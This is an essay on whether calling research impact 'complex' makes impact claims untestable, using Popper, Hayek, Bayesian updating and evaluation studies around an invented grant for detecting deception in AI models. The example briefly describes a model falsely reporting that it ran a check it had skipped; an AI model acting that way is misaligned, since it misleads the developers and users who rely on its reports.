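# Does Appealing to Complexity Make Research Impact Claims Untestable?

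## What an impact claim says and what could show it false

An impact claim states that an activity caused, or will cause, a change in the world beyond the activity's own products. Research organizations make such claims when they apply for money and when they report how they spent it, and funders rely on them to choose between applicants. Many organizations add that their impact is complex, meaning that it results from many interacting causes along paths nobody can foresee, and conclude that nobody should judge it step by step. This is a familiar dispute in research for international development ("R4D"). *The R4D Evaluation Challenge and Opportunity* describes academics who dislike linear evaluation because research takes unpredictable routes to impact, and development practitioners who find that the academics' own standards don't extend to effects on people's lives.

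### A million-dollar example

Suppose a foundation gives $1 million over two years to a small team that studies how to detect deception in AI models, such as a model reporting that it ran a check it had skipped. This is a problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The team justifies its request in one sentence, saying that the work will make deployed systems (those used outside the laboratory) safer. The grant and all the figures for it below are invented.

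Evaluators sort the results of a grant into levels. The glossary of the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* defines outputs as the products and services that an activity yields. Outcomes are the short-term and medium-term effects of those outputs, usually changes in the behavior of people or organizations. Impact covers the long-term effects, good or bad, intended or not. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines assumptions as the conditions that must hold for one level to bring about the next.

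| Level | In the example | Assumption needed to reach the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $1 million and two years of the team's time | The team can build a working detector |
| Output | A published method and free software that flags probable deception | The detector works on commercial models as well as on the team's test models |
| Outcome | Two AI developers run the detector before they release a model | The developers fix or hold back the models it flags |
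| Impact | People who use deployed systems meet less deception | |

The middle column alone is a logic model, a diagram or table of what a program does and what should result. The World Bank group notes that many logic models list the levels without explaining how they connect. The last column partly explains the connections, which makes the table the start of a theory of change, an account of the steps by which an activity should lead to its effect and the assumptions behind each step. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, says a theory of change should also cover how strong the evidence is for each assumption, what else is going on around the program, and ideally all the reasons the steps might fail. A logical framework, or logframe, is a management tool that sets indicators and risks beside the levels. Here an indicator might be the number of developers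 running the detector in month 24. All of these can be linear models, which draw a single chain from input to impact.

The chain doesn't show how much of the change is due to the grant. That depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant. If another laboratory would have released an equally good detector six months later, the grant only let people use one six months earlier.

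Attribution ascribes an observed change to a particular cause. OECD/IsDB note that the cause need not have acted alone, but evaluators often tie the word to a comparison with the counterfactual, and this narrower sense is more useful here. Contribution is the part that an activity played alongside others. Delahais (2025), in *Unpacking Complexity*, a talk to Danish evaluators, described a real case. In 2012 the forestry research center CIFOR asked for an evaluation of what research had contributed to sustainable forest management over twenty years, because its main funder had called it useless and was threatening to stop paying. Research could plainly have helped in many ways, but it was clearly not the only influence and probably not the main one. It was therefore reasonable for CIFOR to claim contribution, though this was still a claim about causes and could have been wrong.

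### What the word "complex" covers

*Handling complexity in policy evaluation*, a supplement to the *Magenta Book* by Bicket, Christie and colleagues, lists properties of complex systems instead of choosing a single definition of complexity. Three of these properties recur in impact claims.

- *Emergence* is the appearance, in a whole, of properties that nobody could easily predict from the parts. A queue is an everyday case: it forms from people's reactions to one another, and no one person makes it.
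- *Nonlinearity* means that effects are out of proportion to causes. A six-week weight loss program had an effect, while a three-week program with similar content had very little, rather than half as much.
- *Feedback* occurs when the result of a process alters the next round of the same process. A cold body shivers, the shivering warms it, and the warmth stops the shivering. Feedback can also amplify a change.

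We can still observe systems with these properties. Comparing the two versions of the weight loss program showed that it was nonlinear. The step from these properties to a conclusion about how to judge the program needs examining. In this report, "complexity framing" means describing effects as emergent, nonlinear or unpredictable and drawing a conclusion from that about how to judge the work.

### What a testable claim rules out

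The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known account of testability. In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, Popper (1957) recalled telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child's case in 1919. Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings. Popper came to think that the theory could fit any human behavior. It could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it by his need to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child by his need to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Adler's admirers saw this fit as the theory's great strength, but Popper decided that it was a weakness.

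Popper's contrasting example was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars near the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Astronomers photographed an eclipse in 1919 and found the shift. Popper argued that the theory would have been refuted if the shift had been definitely absent, and that most people before Einstein would have expected no shift. He concluded that a good theory rules out some conceivable events, and the more it rules out, the better. Testability therefore comes in degrees, and a confirmation counts only when the prediction was risky.

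The claim "the work will make deployed systems safer" rules out very little. The claim "By the end of 2028, at least two of the ten largest developers will run the team's detector before each release" would be false if only one developer did so, or none did. A claim can rule something out without forecasting a specific event. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that for complex phenomena, predicting a pattern can be enough.

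Popper thought that an untestable idea could still be true, and that Freud and Adler had probably seen some things correctly. An untestable claim about the grant might likewise be true, but the foundation could not learn that from the results.

### Why a failed prediction does not say what went wrong

Refutation is less clear-cut than the eclipse story suggests. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. To derive an observable prediction from a hypothesis, a scientist also needs background theories, working instruments and assumptions about the surroundings. When the prediction fails, the fault may lie in the hypothesis or in any of these, and the scientist cannot tell which from the experiment alone.

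Heino (2017), in *The scientific foundation of intervention evaluation*, applied the argument to programs that try to change behavior. Simplified and fitted to the grant, his formula reads:

(theory and delivery and context and measurement) → (if the foundation makes the grant, deployed systems become safer)

Suppose the foundation makes the grant and the systems become no safer. The right-hand side is then false, so at least one of the four items on the left-hand side must be false too. Perhaps the signs of deception that the team found in its test models do not exist in commercial ones (theory). The team may have lost its best engineer and never finished the software (delivery). Developers may have switched to a kind of model that the detector cannot read (context). Or the detector may work so well that the count of known deceptions went up, making a good result look bad (measurement).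 Success is no easier to interpret, since it supports the four items only as a bundle. Heino's example is a fitness program whose participants move more simply because they know they are wearing an activity monitor.

A good excuse for a failed prediction is one that can itself be checked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, near the sun, but that explanation failed, and the anomaly remained until Einstein. A team that blames delivery can meet the same standard, because an unfinished detector leaves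 records such as late code, an unfilled post or an unspent budget line. Popper objected to a different sort of rescue, in which admirers add an assumption or reinterpret the theory only to save it.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Most evidence about a grant neither refutes the claim nor proves it. The likelihood ratio measures how far the evidence should move an opinion. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if a rival explanation is true. The rival here is that the funded work made no difference. To update, multiply the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

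odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Say a program officer gives the team's claim a 20% chance and the rival 80%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The team then publishes a well-received paper. She thinks this was 95% likely if the work will make systems safer and 80% likely if it will make no difference, since capable teams usually publish. The paper therefore multiplies her odds by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, which raises them to about 0.30. Her probability for the team's claim rises only from 20% to about 23%.

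| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the work made no difference | Likelihood ratio | The officer's 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team publishes a well-received paper | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |
| It publishes no such paper | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 6% |
| A developer fixes a deceptive model that only the detector had flagged | 0.40 | 0.04 | 10 | 71% |
| No developer reports such a case | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 14% |

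Evaluators who reconstruct single cases have names for these patterns, which the World Bank group's glossary defines. The paper resembles a hoop test, which badly hurts the claim if failed but hardly helps it if passed. The repaired model is closer to a smoking gun, because finding it strongly supports the claim but not finding it is only weak evidence against the claim. A test that is strong in both directions is "doubly decisive", and one that is weak in both is a "straw in the wind". Heino, following the psychologist Paul Meehl, makes the related point that a theory's successful prediction is more impressive the less probable the result would be without the theory.

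If the team appeals to complexity and holds that its impact is so unpredictable that each result is as probable under its claim as under the rival, every likelihood ratio is 1. The officer's probability for the claim then stays at 20%, whatever happens over the two years.

### Three ways to escape a test

The charge is that an organization can treat any result, including none, as expected if it calls its impact emergent and nonlinear. Delahais regards complexity as a basic property of the world, but he observed that people often use it as an excuse. He asked his audience whether it had become "the perfect scapegoat" for policies that fail or are hard to evaluate.

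Lowe argues in *How measuring impact gets in the way of real world change* that, for almost all useful social change, the effects of one program are so entangled with other influences that nobody can construct a reliable counterfactual. On this view, a funder who insists on a linear chain from activity to impact gets invented data and no accountability.

Both sides call things "untestable" that differ in kind, and the remedies differ accordingly.

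Some claims are **untestable in principle** because they fit every possible observation equally well, however much evidence anyone collects. One example is "Whatever happens, AI would have been more dangerous without this grant, through influences that leave no trace." Popper put the theories of Freud and Adler in this category. If Lowe's argument held without exception, all claims about the impact of a single program would belong here too, including favorable ones. Rewording such a claim can't make it testable unless it changes what the organization is claiming, and a funder can only set the claim aside and decide on other grounds.

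An impact claim can be untestable because of its wording. "The project will contribute to a safer AI ecosystem" includes no date, system or definition of "safer". Relevant observations exist, but the claim doesn't specify any, so the team can decide what it meant after seeing the results. Popper made this criticism of astrologers, whose predictions are so vague that they can hardly fail. The team can fix the problem in little more than an afternoon by writing down beforehand what it would count as failure.

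**A claim can go untested in practice because nobody checks it.** The forecast that two of the ten largest developers will run the detector by the end of 2028 is testable, but it will go untested if no one asks the developers in 2029 or if they keep their release checks secret. The claim about impact needs more preparation because it depends on a baseline, a record of conditions before the program began. A foundation that did not find out at the start how often deployed models deceive their users cannot tell three years later whether they do so less. The *Magenta Book* urges departments to plan evaluations early, partly because collecting data costs less as part of the program than afterwards. Without that planning, the team's paper may gather citations for years while no developer installs the software, and nobody at the foundation will know.

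## What can still be predicted in a complex system

Lowe's argument about entangled influences would make almost every claim about a single program's impact untestable. Emergence, nonlinearity and feedback make some predictions impossible but leave others possible. Hayek made the best-known attempt to distinguish the two.

### Hayek's pattern predictions

Hayek (1964) notes in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* that an equation describes a whole class of cases. The formula y = a + bx covers countless straight lines and gives a particular one only when a and b have values. Hayek measured the complexity of a phenomenon by the smallest number of variables a formula needs to reproduce its characteristic pattern. Markets and evolving species involve so many variables that nobody can collect all the values, so the theory has to stay algebraic, with variables left unfilled. It can predict what kind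 of order will appear under certain conditions, which Hayek called a pattern prediction, but not a particular price or animal.

One of Hayek's examples is the economist Léon Walras's system of equations relating the prices and quantities of all goods. Calculating actual prices from it would require data that the theory's founders thought it absurd to expect anyone to collect in full. Hayek's favorite example was Darwin's theory of natural selection, which does not predict which species will exist but does rule out some outcomes. Hayek would have counted it as refuted if horses began to give birth to winged foals, or if cutting off a paw in generation after generation of dogs led to puppies born without that paw.

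Hayek wrote the essay for a volume in honor of Popper, and he conceded that such theories do poorly by Popper's standard. A pattern fits many particular circumstances, so it rules out fewer events than a precise forecast and gives critics fewer chances to refute it. Hayek accepted this because in many fields a pattern may be all the theoretical knowledge anyone can get. He thought scientists should make their theories as falsifiable as they can, but should also push into fields where falsifiability falls as they advance. (In his Nobel lecture, he described the opposite mistake, a theory of unemployment that had strong quantitative support but that he thought was false.) He conceded only that these theories are less falsifiable, which does not justify a theory that rules out nothing.

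### Comparing degrees of falsifiability

Popper called one claim more falsifiable than another if every observation that would refute the second would also refute the first, and some observations would refute only the first. By this definition, "all planets move in circles" is more falsifiable than "all planets move in ellipses". A circle is a special case of an ellipse, so any orbit that refutes the claim about ellipses also refutes the claim about circles, while a planet on a stretched ellipse refutes only the claim about circles. The definition can't rank some pairs of claims. A planet on a stretched ellipse refutes "all planets move in circles" but not "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses", while a moon on an egg-shaped orbit refutes the second claim but not the first.

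Popper also counted the observations needed to refute a hypothesis. A circle can pass through any three points that do not lie on one line, so an astronomer needs at least four recorded positions to refute the hypothesis that an orbit is circular. For an ellipse, Popper's figure was six. He thought Kepler succeeded partly because he started with the circle, which he could refute before moving on.

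The same ranking works for the detector grant. "At least two of the ten largest developers will run the detector by the end of 2028" is more falsifiable than "at least one will run it by the end of 2030". The weaker forecast can still be tested, and a team that knows little about how developers make decisions might reasonably choose it.

Popper's guide to how hard a theory is to refute, the number of adjustable quantities in it, is flawed. By his count, a theory with few of them should be easy to refute. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2005), in *Popper, Falsification and the VC-dimension*, compare his count with the VC-dimension, a measure from machine learning. The VC-dimension of a family of curves is the largest number of points, in some arrangement, that the family can separate correctly however they are labeled plus or minus. It is three for straight lines in a plane. It has no limit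 for waves whose only adjustable number is frequency, because for any number of points there is an arrangement in which each possible labeling has a frequency that fits it.

A single vague term can also make an impact claim untestable. "This work will matter eventually" leaves only the date open, but no year's results can refute it.

### A system that nobody can forecast and anyone can test

The logistic map is a rule that a reader can check on a pocket calculator. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and apply

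next x = 4x(1 − x)

again and again. The rule is nonlinear, and it has feedback because each result goes into the next round. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by one part in two thousand.

| Step | Start at 0.2000 | Start at 0.2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A small gap between two runs roughly doubles at each step, on average. Measuring the start ten times more accurately therefore extends a useful forecast by only three or four steps, and rounding error makes a sixteen-digit calculation unreliable after about fifty. No measurement of the start could be accurate enough to forecast step 1,000.

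The long-run pattern can still be predicted. If x = sin²θ for some angle θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle. For nearly every starting value, repeated doubling spreads the angles evenly, though there are exceptions such as 0.75, which the rule turns into itself. The value x is below 0.1 when sin θ is below √0.1, or about 0.316, which means an angle of less than 18.4 degrees out of the 90 that cover every x from 0 to 1. So about 20.5% of long-run values should fall below 0.1.

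We can test this by starting 100 runs at random points and looking at the thousandth value of each. Under a rival theory, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so we would expect 10 values below 0.1 instead of 20 or 21. A count of 20 would be about 84 times as probable under the doubling theory as under the rival, and a count of 10 would be about 53 times as probable under the rival as under the doubling theory. Either count would be strong evidence, even though nobody could have forecast any of the 100 values.

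Hayek may therefore have conceded more about testability than he needed to. Moldoveanu, who introduced a reprint of *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, notes that Hayek finished it two years before Edward Lorenz published the paper that started chaos theory. Chaos theory predicts patterns of behavior instead of single events, as Hayek had said a science of complexity must. But Moldoveanu adds that mathematicians can often condense a pattern into a single quantity, such as the boundary between ordered and disordered behavior, and then test it as strictly as Popper demanded. A researcher who wants such a test has to be willing to predict that quantity instead of a single event.

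The two runs in the table can also represent a world with and without a tiny intervention. Adding 0.0001 at the start raised the value at step 10 by 0.10 and lowered the value at step 12 by 0.25. Nobody who measured the start to three digits could have predicted even the direction of these changes, but the long-run share of values below 0.1 is 20.5% either way. If an intervention instead changes the rule, replacing 4 with 3.2, nearly every run settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, and values stop falling below 0.1. A few dozen steps can therefore refute a claim to have changed the rule.

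A grant might work in either way. It might pay for a chance conversation that changes who works on what ten years later, in ways nobody can foresee. Or it might lead to a check that every developer runs before release, which is closer to a change in the rule and should have a visible effect on how often deceptive models are released.

### When the model itself is incomplete

The logistic map is easier than real life in one respect, because we know its whole rule and only the starting value is uncertain. No one has such a rule for how AI developers respond to safety research. Scheall's *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* distinguishes two kinds of ignorance that Hayek's essay conflates. With a data problem, scientists have the right equations but cannot fill in the values, whereas with a theory problem the equations lack some of the variables or connections, so no amount of data would yield a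 full forecast. Hayek remarked that explaining almost any event in society takes knowledge from several disciplines, and Scheall adds that some of the necessary knowledge may not belong to any existing discipline.

Scheall places predictions on a scale of "predictive degree" from 0, where a prediction rules out nothing, to 1, where it rules out every possible event but one. Removing one variable from a complete theory removes at least one part of the predicted pattern, leaving a partial pattern prediction. If enough variables are missing, the degree falls to 0. Which variables are missing also matters, since an explanation of an economic event loses more without economics than without anthropology. Scheall finds no general way to tell whether a complete theory without data rules out more than a partial theory with all its data.

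Scheall argues that a partial pattern prediction can fail even if its author admits that the model has gaps. A prediction with a degree above 0 forbids at least one event, and observing that event falsifies the prediction, though not conclusively, because Duhem's point applies here as well. In Scheall's comic example, a believer in white swans hears of black swans in Australia and replies that the climate there makes bird watchers see colors inverted. Scheall holds that only a prediction of degree 1 could be conclusively falsified, and that the sciences of complex phenomena never reach that degree. Even this seems too generous to precise predictions, since a physicist can still blame the instrument when one fails.

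Scheall does not address when an excuse is acceptable. Defenders of an incomplete model can say that a missing variable spoiled the prediction, and sometimes they will be right. As with Neptune, somebody has to be able to check the excuse. Suppose the detector team predicts that developers who run its software will release fewer deceptive models than other developers, and a later count finds no difference. The team replies that its model left out a new law that made all developers more careful. If that is right, deception should have fallen in both groups after the law took effect. If it stayed level, the excuse fails too. If the team says only that some unmodeled factor must have intervened, no record could contradict it, and the team has reduced its own prediction to degree 0.

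### What evaluators have taken from complexity science

Evaluators who call a program complex seldom say which theory of complexity they mean. Mowles (2014), in *Complex, but not quite complex enough*, reviewed how evaluation scholars use these theories and found that many scholars treat several of them as one. He draws on the organization theorist Ralph Stacey to explain how the models differ.

| Theory | Typical model | What the model does |
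|---|---|---|
| Mathematical chaos | An equation whose output becomes its next input | Settles, cycles or moves erratically, depending on one number in the equation |
| Dissipative structures | A liquid that takes in heat | Jumps to a new ordered state at a critical point, and loses it without the energy |
| Adaptive systems with identical agents | Simulated birds that each follow three rules | Forms a flock without a leader, and never anything except a flock |
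| Adaptive systems with diverse agents | Simulated hosts and predators | Produces patterns that the programmer could not have predicted |

Models of complex systems differ in how predictable their results are. The simulated birds always flock, so a run without a flock would count against the model. Only the models with diverse agents produce anything like the open-ended novelty that grant applications tend to invoke, and even with those, a programmer can run the simulation many times and count how often each kind of pattern appears. Saying that "complexity science" shows a result to be unpredictable therefore conveys very little unless the speaker names the model and the result.

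Mowles finds that some scholars claim too much from complexity science and others too little. Marra, who claims too much, inferred from it that every group of people produces a hierarchy of roles, and Mowles cannot trace how she got from her sources to that conclusion. Michael Patton and Patricia Rogers, two prominent writers on evaluation, claim too little because they treat emergence as the opposite of tight planning, present in some programs and absent from others. Mowles thinks emergence in social life is the interplay of everyone's intentions, which continues however tightly anyone plans. If he is right, every program's results are emergent, including those of programs that funders routinely judge by their results, so emergence cannot exempt a particular program from that judgment.

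He is equally wary of applying models to society. He cites two modelers, de Marchi and Page, for the view that mathematical models reveal truths about mathematical objects and not much about the real world. This limit also applies to the logistic map, which disproves the general claim that a system that can't be forecast can't be tested, but is no evidence that AI development follows a similar rule.

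Mowles mainly criticises a scheme by Glouberman and Zimmerman (2002), which sorts problems into simple, complicated and complex. In the scheme, following a recipe is simple, sending a rocket to the moon is complicated, and raising a child is complex, because success with one child does not guarantee success with the next. Mowles objects that a moon flight is full of improvisation and surprise, as Apollo 13 showed, and that even a cook has to interpret a recipe. In his view, all human interaction is complex, and the scheme lets evaluators admit complexity only where it suits them.

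Mowles is right about the cook and the engineers, but this does less damage to the scheme than he thinks. The scheme sorts problems by whether success repeats, and people can improvise and still get the same result each time. Mowles accepts that one can see whether a rocket has landed on the moon. He calls this a very narrow sense of the matter, but it is the sense needed to test a claim. His account of chaos also weakens his argument, because the same equation can behave steadily or wildly depending on its parameter. Even if every system were nonlinear, some could still be predictable. When the parameter in the logistic map is 2.8 instead of 4, every starting value between 0 and 1 leads to about 0.64 and stays there.

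Raising a child, the scheme's own example of a complex problem, has some predictable outcomes. No formula guarantees how one child will turn out, but measles vaccination reliably lowers the number of cases in a large group of children.

Mowles still has a point about who decides which projects count as complex. An applicant's calling a project complex doesn't establish whether its results will repeat. That takes evidence, such as how widely the results of similar grants have varied. He concludes that generalizing from one program's success is always a matter of probability. Claims about probability can fail when tested, as the 20.5% share could have.

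### Which claims about the grant can still fail

Sorting the detector team's possible claims shows where complexity does take testability away.

| Claim | Can results count against it? |
|---|---|
| The grant will prevent one particular accident in 2040 | No. Nobody can forecast that far, and nobody can rerun history without the grant |
| A workshop that the grant paid for will turn out to have steered the field toward safety | Not as it stands. Small early differences can push either way, and the claim names no trace that they would leave |
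| Two of the ten largest developers will run the detector by the end of 2028 | Yes. The chain is short and the date is fixed |
| Developers who run it will release deceptive models less often than those who do not | Yes, given enough developers or releases to compare |
| The detector will go on working when developers change to a new kind of model | Yes. One clear failure would refute it |

The accident in 2040 can't be predicted even in principle, because better measurement would extend the forecast only a little. The workshop's effects are easier to study, since an evaluator might afterwards trace a single path from it through emails, drafts and interviews, and evaluators have methods for testing that kind of contribution. But a finding about one path would not establish the original claim that the field as a whole ended up safer than it otherwise would have been.

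Testing a predicted pattern takes more data than testing a single predicted event. In the logistic example, one value below 0.1 is only about twice as probable under the doubling theory as under its rival, and it took a hundred runs to raise that ratio to 84. A single grant usually supplies one outcome, so a team that says its impact will show only as a pattern has to find comparable cases, such as other developers, releases or grants, in which the pattern should appear.

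## How an appeal to complexity can protect a claim from failure

Suppose the forecast that two of the ten largest developers will run the detector by the end of 2028 fails because only one does. The team could hide the failure in its final report in at least six ways.

| Move | How the team might word it |
|---|---|
| An open list of outcomes | "Success could take many forms, from new hires to a change in norms" |
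| No date | "Research of this kind can take decades to pay off" |
| Contribution with no size and no rival | "We contributed to developers' growing attention to deception" |
| Credit after the event | "One of our workshops led to a new government testing program" |
| Failure as learning | "We learned a great deal about what developers need" |
| Complexity mentioned late | "Adoption depends on a complex ecosystem that nobody can predict" |

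All six sentences could be true, but they cause trouble when the program officer treats them as evidence. She starts by giving the team's claim a 20% chance of being right, against the rival explanation that the work made no difference. The moves either bring the likelihood ratio close to 1, so she learns little, or lead her to use the wrong ratio.

### Twenty ways to succeed

A team that calls its impact emergent can justify not naming an outcome in advance, since nobody can foresee which one will occur. Suppose the team will count any of twenty outcomes as success, such as a citation in a new law, a hire by a developer or a follow-up grant from another funder. Each outcome has a 10% chance of happening if the grant does nothing and a 15% chance if it works, independently of the others. The chance that at least one happens is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, if the grant does nothing, and 1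 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%, if it works.

| What the officer observes | Probability if the grant works | Probability if it made no difference | Likelihood ratio | Her 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the twenty happens | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 21% |
| None of the twenty happens | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 7% |
| One outcome, named in advance, happens | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 27% |
| That named outcome does not happen | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 19% |
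| She checks all twenty, and exactly one happened | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 11% |

If none of the twenty outcomes happened, that would be strong evidence against the claim, but this is rare, because seven in eight useless grants will have at least one success to report. A single success (last row) is also evidence against the claim, because about three of the twenty outcomes should happen if the grant works and about two if it makes no difference. The final report will still present that success as evidence in favor.

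A long list weakens the test only when any item counts as success and the rest are ignored. An officer who checked all twenty outcomes and found that five had happened would have a ratio of 3.2, which is better evidence than one named outcome can give. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. If they tended to happen together, the ratio for "at least one" would be higher than 1.09, and it would reach 1.5 if all twenty always happened together.

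Some researchers recommend the open list. *EQUIP Healthcare*, a paper on making primary care fairer, passes on advice from writers on complexity to "broaden definitions of intervention success" and to allow changes of direction. They have a fair reason, since a program that adapts to each clinic may do different things in different places.

Brainard and Hunter (2016), in *Do complexity-informed health interventions work?*, screened thousands of records for health programs whose designers had explicitly used complexity science, and kept 22 from Britain, Canada and the United States. Six of the seven British and Canadian programs aimed to change how staff thought and had no specific target outcome, while fourteen of the fifteen American programs had targets such as fewer hospital infections. Brainard and Hunter found no reports of harmful changes linked to any of the 22 programs, though some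 measures failed to improve.

That clean record comes partly from the review's rules, which admitted a program only if its evaluators had observed at least one specific change they thought the program might have caused. The programs without targets weren't careless. The British and Canadian reports scored higher on the review's quality scale than the American ones, partly because they looked for unintended consequences more often. But four of the seven measured change only by what participants said about themselves. The review documents missing targets but can't show how often they hid failures.

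### Outcomes with no date and no size

Leaving out the date protects a claim in the same way as leaving the list of outcomes open. Suppose a large developer has a 10% chance each year of adopting a detector of this kind without the grant, and a 15% chance with it. Over twenty years, the chances of at least one adoption are again 88% and 96%, so if the claim "a developer will eventually adopt it" comes true, the likelihood ratio is 1.09. Each year without an adoption has a ratio of 0.94, which is easy to dismiss. Ten such years multiply to 0.56, which should lower the officer's probability from 20% to 12%, but nobody does the multiplication if the team can say "not yet" every year.

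Research can take a long time to have an impact, and a team may honestly expect nothing before year fifteen. Five years without impact are then about as likely if the team's claim is true as if it is false, so the officer should not count them against the team, provided it stated that expectation at the start. But the team can't then count an adoption in year three as confirmation, because its own account made early adoption improbable.

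"Contributed to" leaves out the size of the effect. Suppose a developer has a 40% chance of adopting some check for deception without a grant. If the grant adds 20 percentage points, adoption becomes 1.5 times as likely (60/40). If it adds two points, adoption becomes 1.05 times as likely, and if it adds a tenth of a point, 1.0025 times. The grant contributed in all three cases, so a team that states no size can always say it meant the smallest, and no evidence that the foundation could afford to collect would distinguish that effect from none.

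The rival explanation matters as much as the size. If a new law had already made adoption 95% likely, even a grant that made it certain would raise its probability by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. An officer who hears about the adoption but not the law will give the team far too much credit.

The programs that Brainard and Hunter reviewed have this problem too. Many had several components, and the review did not require evidence that the part inspired by complexity science had caused the improvement. Brainard and Hunter conclude that programs *compatible* with complexity science seem to work, but that it is still hard to show that planning with complexity in mind added anything, since many of the same elements fit other theories equally well.

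### Credit after the event

A team that assigns credit afterwards, without even an open list, can search everything that happened in AI safety during the grant for something connected to its work. If there are fifty candidates, each with the same 10% and 15% chances of occurring after a useless and a useful grant, the chance that at least one occurs is 99.5% after a useless grant and 99.97% after a useful one, for a ratio of 1.005. The officer reads only about the candidate the team picked. If she takes it for a forecast that came true, she will use a ratio of 1.5 or more and become more confident, when the evidence should hardly have changed her mind.

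Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012), in *Reshaping Institutions*, showed how much room a complex outcome leaves for selective reporting. They studied a program in Sierra Leone that gave communities money for local projects and required them to include marginalized groups, among them women, in decisions. Researchers assigned the program to communities at random, which provided a counterfactual but did not settle what to measure. Institutions have many sides, so the study needed many indicators, which created a temptation to "cherry pick" the flattering ones. The economists therefore wrote down their analysis plan beforehand and, following it, found short-run economic gains but no evidence of stronger institutions. They then showed that, without the plan, they could have produced two divergent accounts of the program's effect on institutions, both wrong. A summary by BITSS, a group that promotes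 research transparency, also titled *Reshaping Institutions*, points readers to the paper's "cherry-picking" table, which displays this flexibility.

This is strong evidence that a multifaceted subject lets an evaluator choose a conclusion, but not that people who talk about complexity choose their conclusions more often than others do. Drug researchers, who usually have one main outcome and no theory of emergence, switch outcomes too. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that trials whose registered main outcome had changed were more likely to report a statistically significant result. This association can't prove that researchers changed the outcome because of the result, though that is the obvious worry. Complexity adds a respectable reason to keep many indicators under consideration.

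### Excuses after a failure

Nearly any team could write "We learned a great deal" after any grant. If the probability of that sentence is 99% whether or not the work made a difference, its likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose the officer thinks there was a 50% chance that two large developers would be running the detector by the end of 2028 if the claim is right, and a 10% chance if the work made no difference. The failed forecast then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.90, or 0.56, and should lower her probability that the claim is right from 20% to 12%. If she accepts "We learned a great deal" in place of the failed forecast, she uses a ratio of 1 and stays at 20%.

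Recording a failure as a failure can help people learn from it. Duncan Green's *So What do I take Away from The Great Evidence Debate* (2013), a post on the Oxfam blog he runs, reports that when the charity's own "effectiveness reviews" found no impact or a negative one, people started to re-examine all their assumptions. They did so because the failure stayed on record. The detector team could likewise name the assumption that proved wrong and say what it would now do differently. Adaptive funding, including the "emergent" philanthropy disputed in 2014, depends on that kind of record, because people can't adapt to a failure that has been reported as a success.

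The problem is subtler when a team brings up complexity only after a disappointment, because the excuse then applies to failures but not to successes. With the same figures, a success is five times as likely if the claim is right (0.50/0.10), so it raises the officer's confidence from 20% to 56%. She expects a success 18% of the time (half of the 20% of cases where the claim is right, plus a tenth of the other 80%). Her average confidence over both results is still 20%, as it should be, since she can't expect in advance to become more confident. If she accepts the excuse whenever the forecast fails, failures leave her at 20%, successes still raise her to 56%, and the average rises to 26%. Over a hundred such grants, if the claim was right in 20, she would end up believing it was right in about 26.

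If a system is too unpredictable for a failure to count against a claim, a success can't consistently count for it either. A team that says this before the results come in is honestly making a weaker claim.

Delahais suspected that complexity had become a scapegoat, but the reviews of health research don't show how often people bring it up only after seeing their results. *Dimensions of the Complexity of Health Interventions* found that 17 of 48 studies considered complexity only at the evaluation stage, but evaluators often plan an evaluation before they have any results. Another 13 studies considered complexity only while developing the program. *Scoping review of complexity theory in health services research* (Thompson, Fazio and colleagues, 2016) found that 29% of 44 studies used complexity theory to interpret their findings. At least one of them used it to explain a success, the better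 control of patients' pain. Neither review compared how often authors turn to complexity after bad results and after good ones, which would be a proper test of Delahais's suspicion.

Brainard and Hunter found that complexity shaped the design of the 22 programs they reviewed but was ignored in many of the evaluations. Anyone who takes complexity seriously should expect side effects and look for them, but only three of the programs were evaluated with objective measures, a search for unintended consequences and a follow-up of about a year or more.

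### Does "emergence" explain anything?

Several of these moves depend on a reason why a missing result is unsurprising, and people often cite "emergence" as that reason. In *The Futility of Emergence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that the word usually explains nothing. He accepted saying that X "emerges from" Y when Y is a specific model with working parts, as when gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, which general relativity describes mathematically. He objected to treating emergence itself as the explanation, as when people say only that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon. Under the usual definition, in which high-level behavior arises from the interaction of many low-level parts, everything larger than a quark is emergent. Accepting that intelligence is emergent allows no new predictions about any mind.

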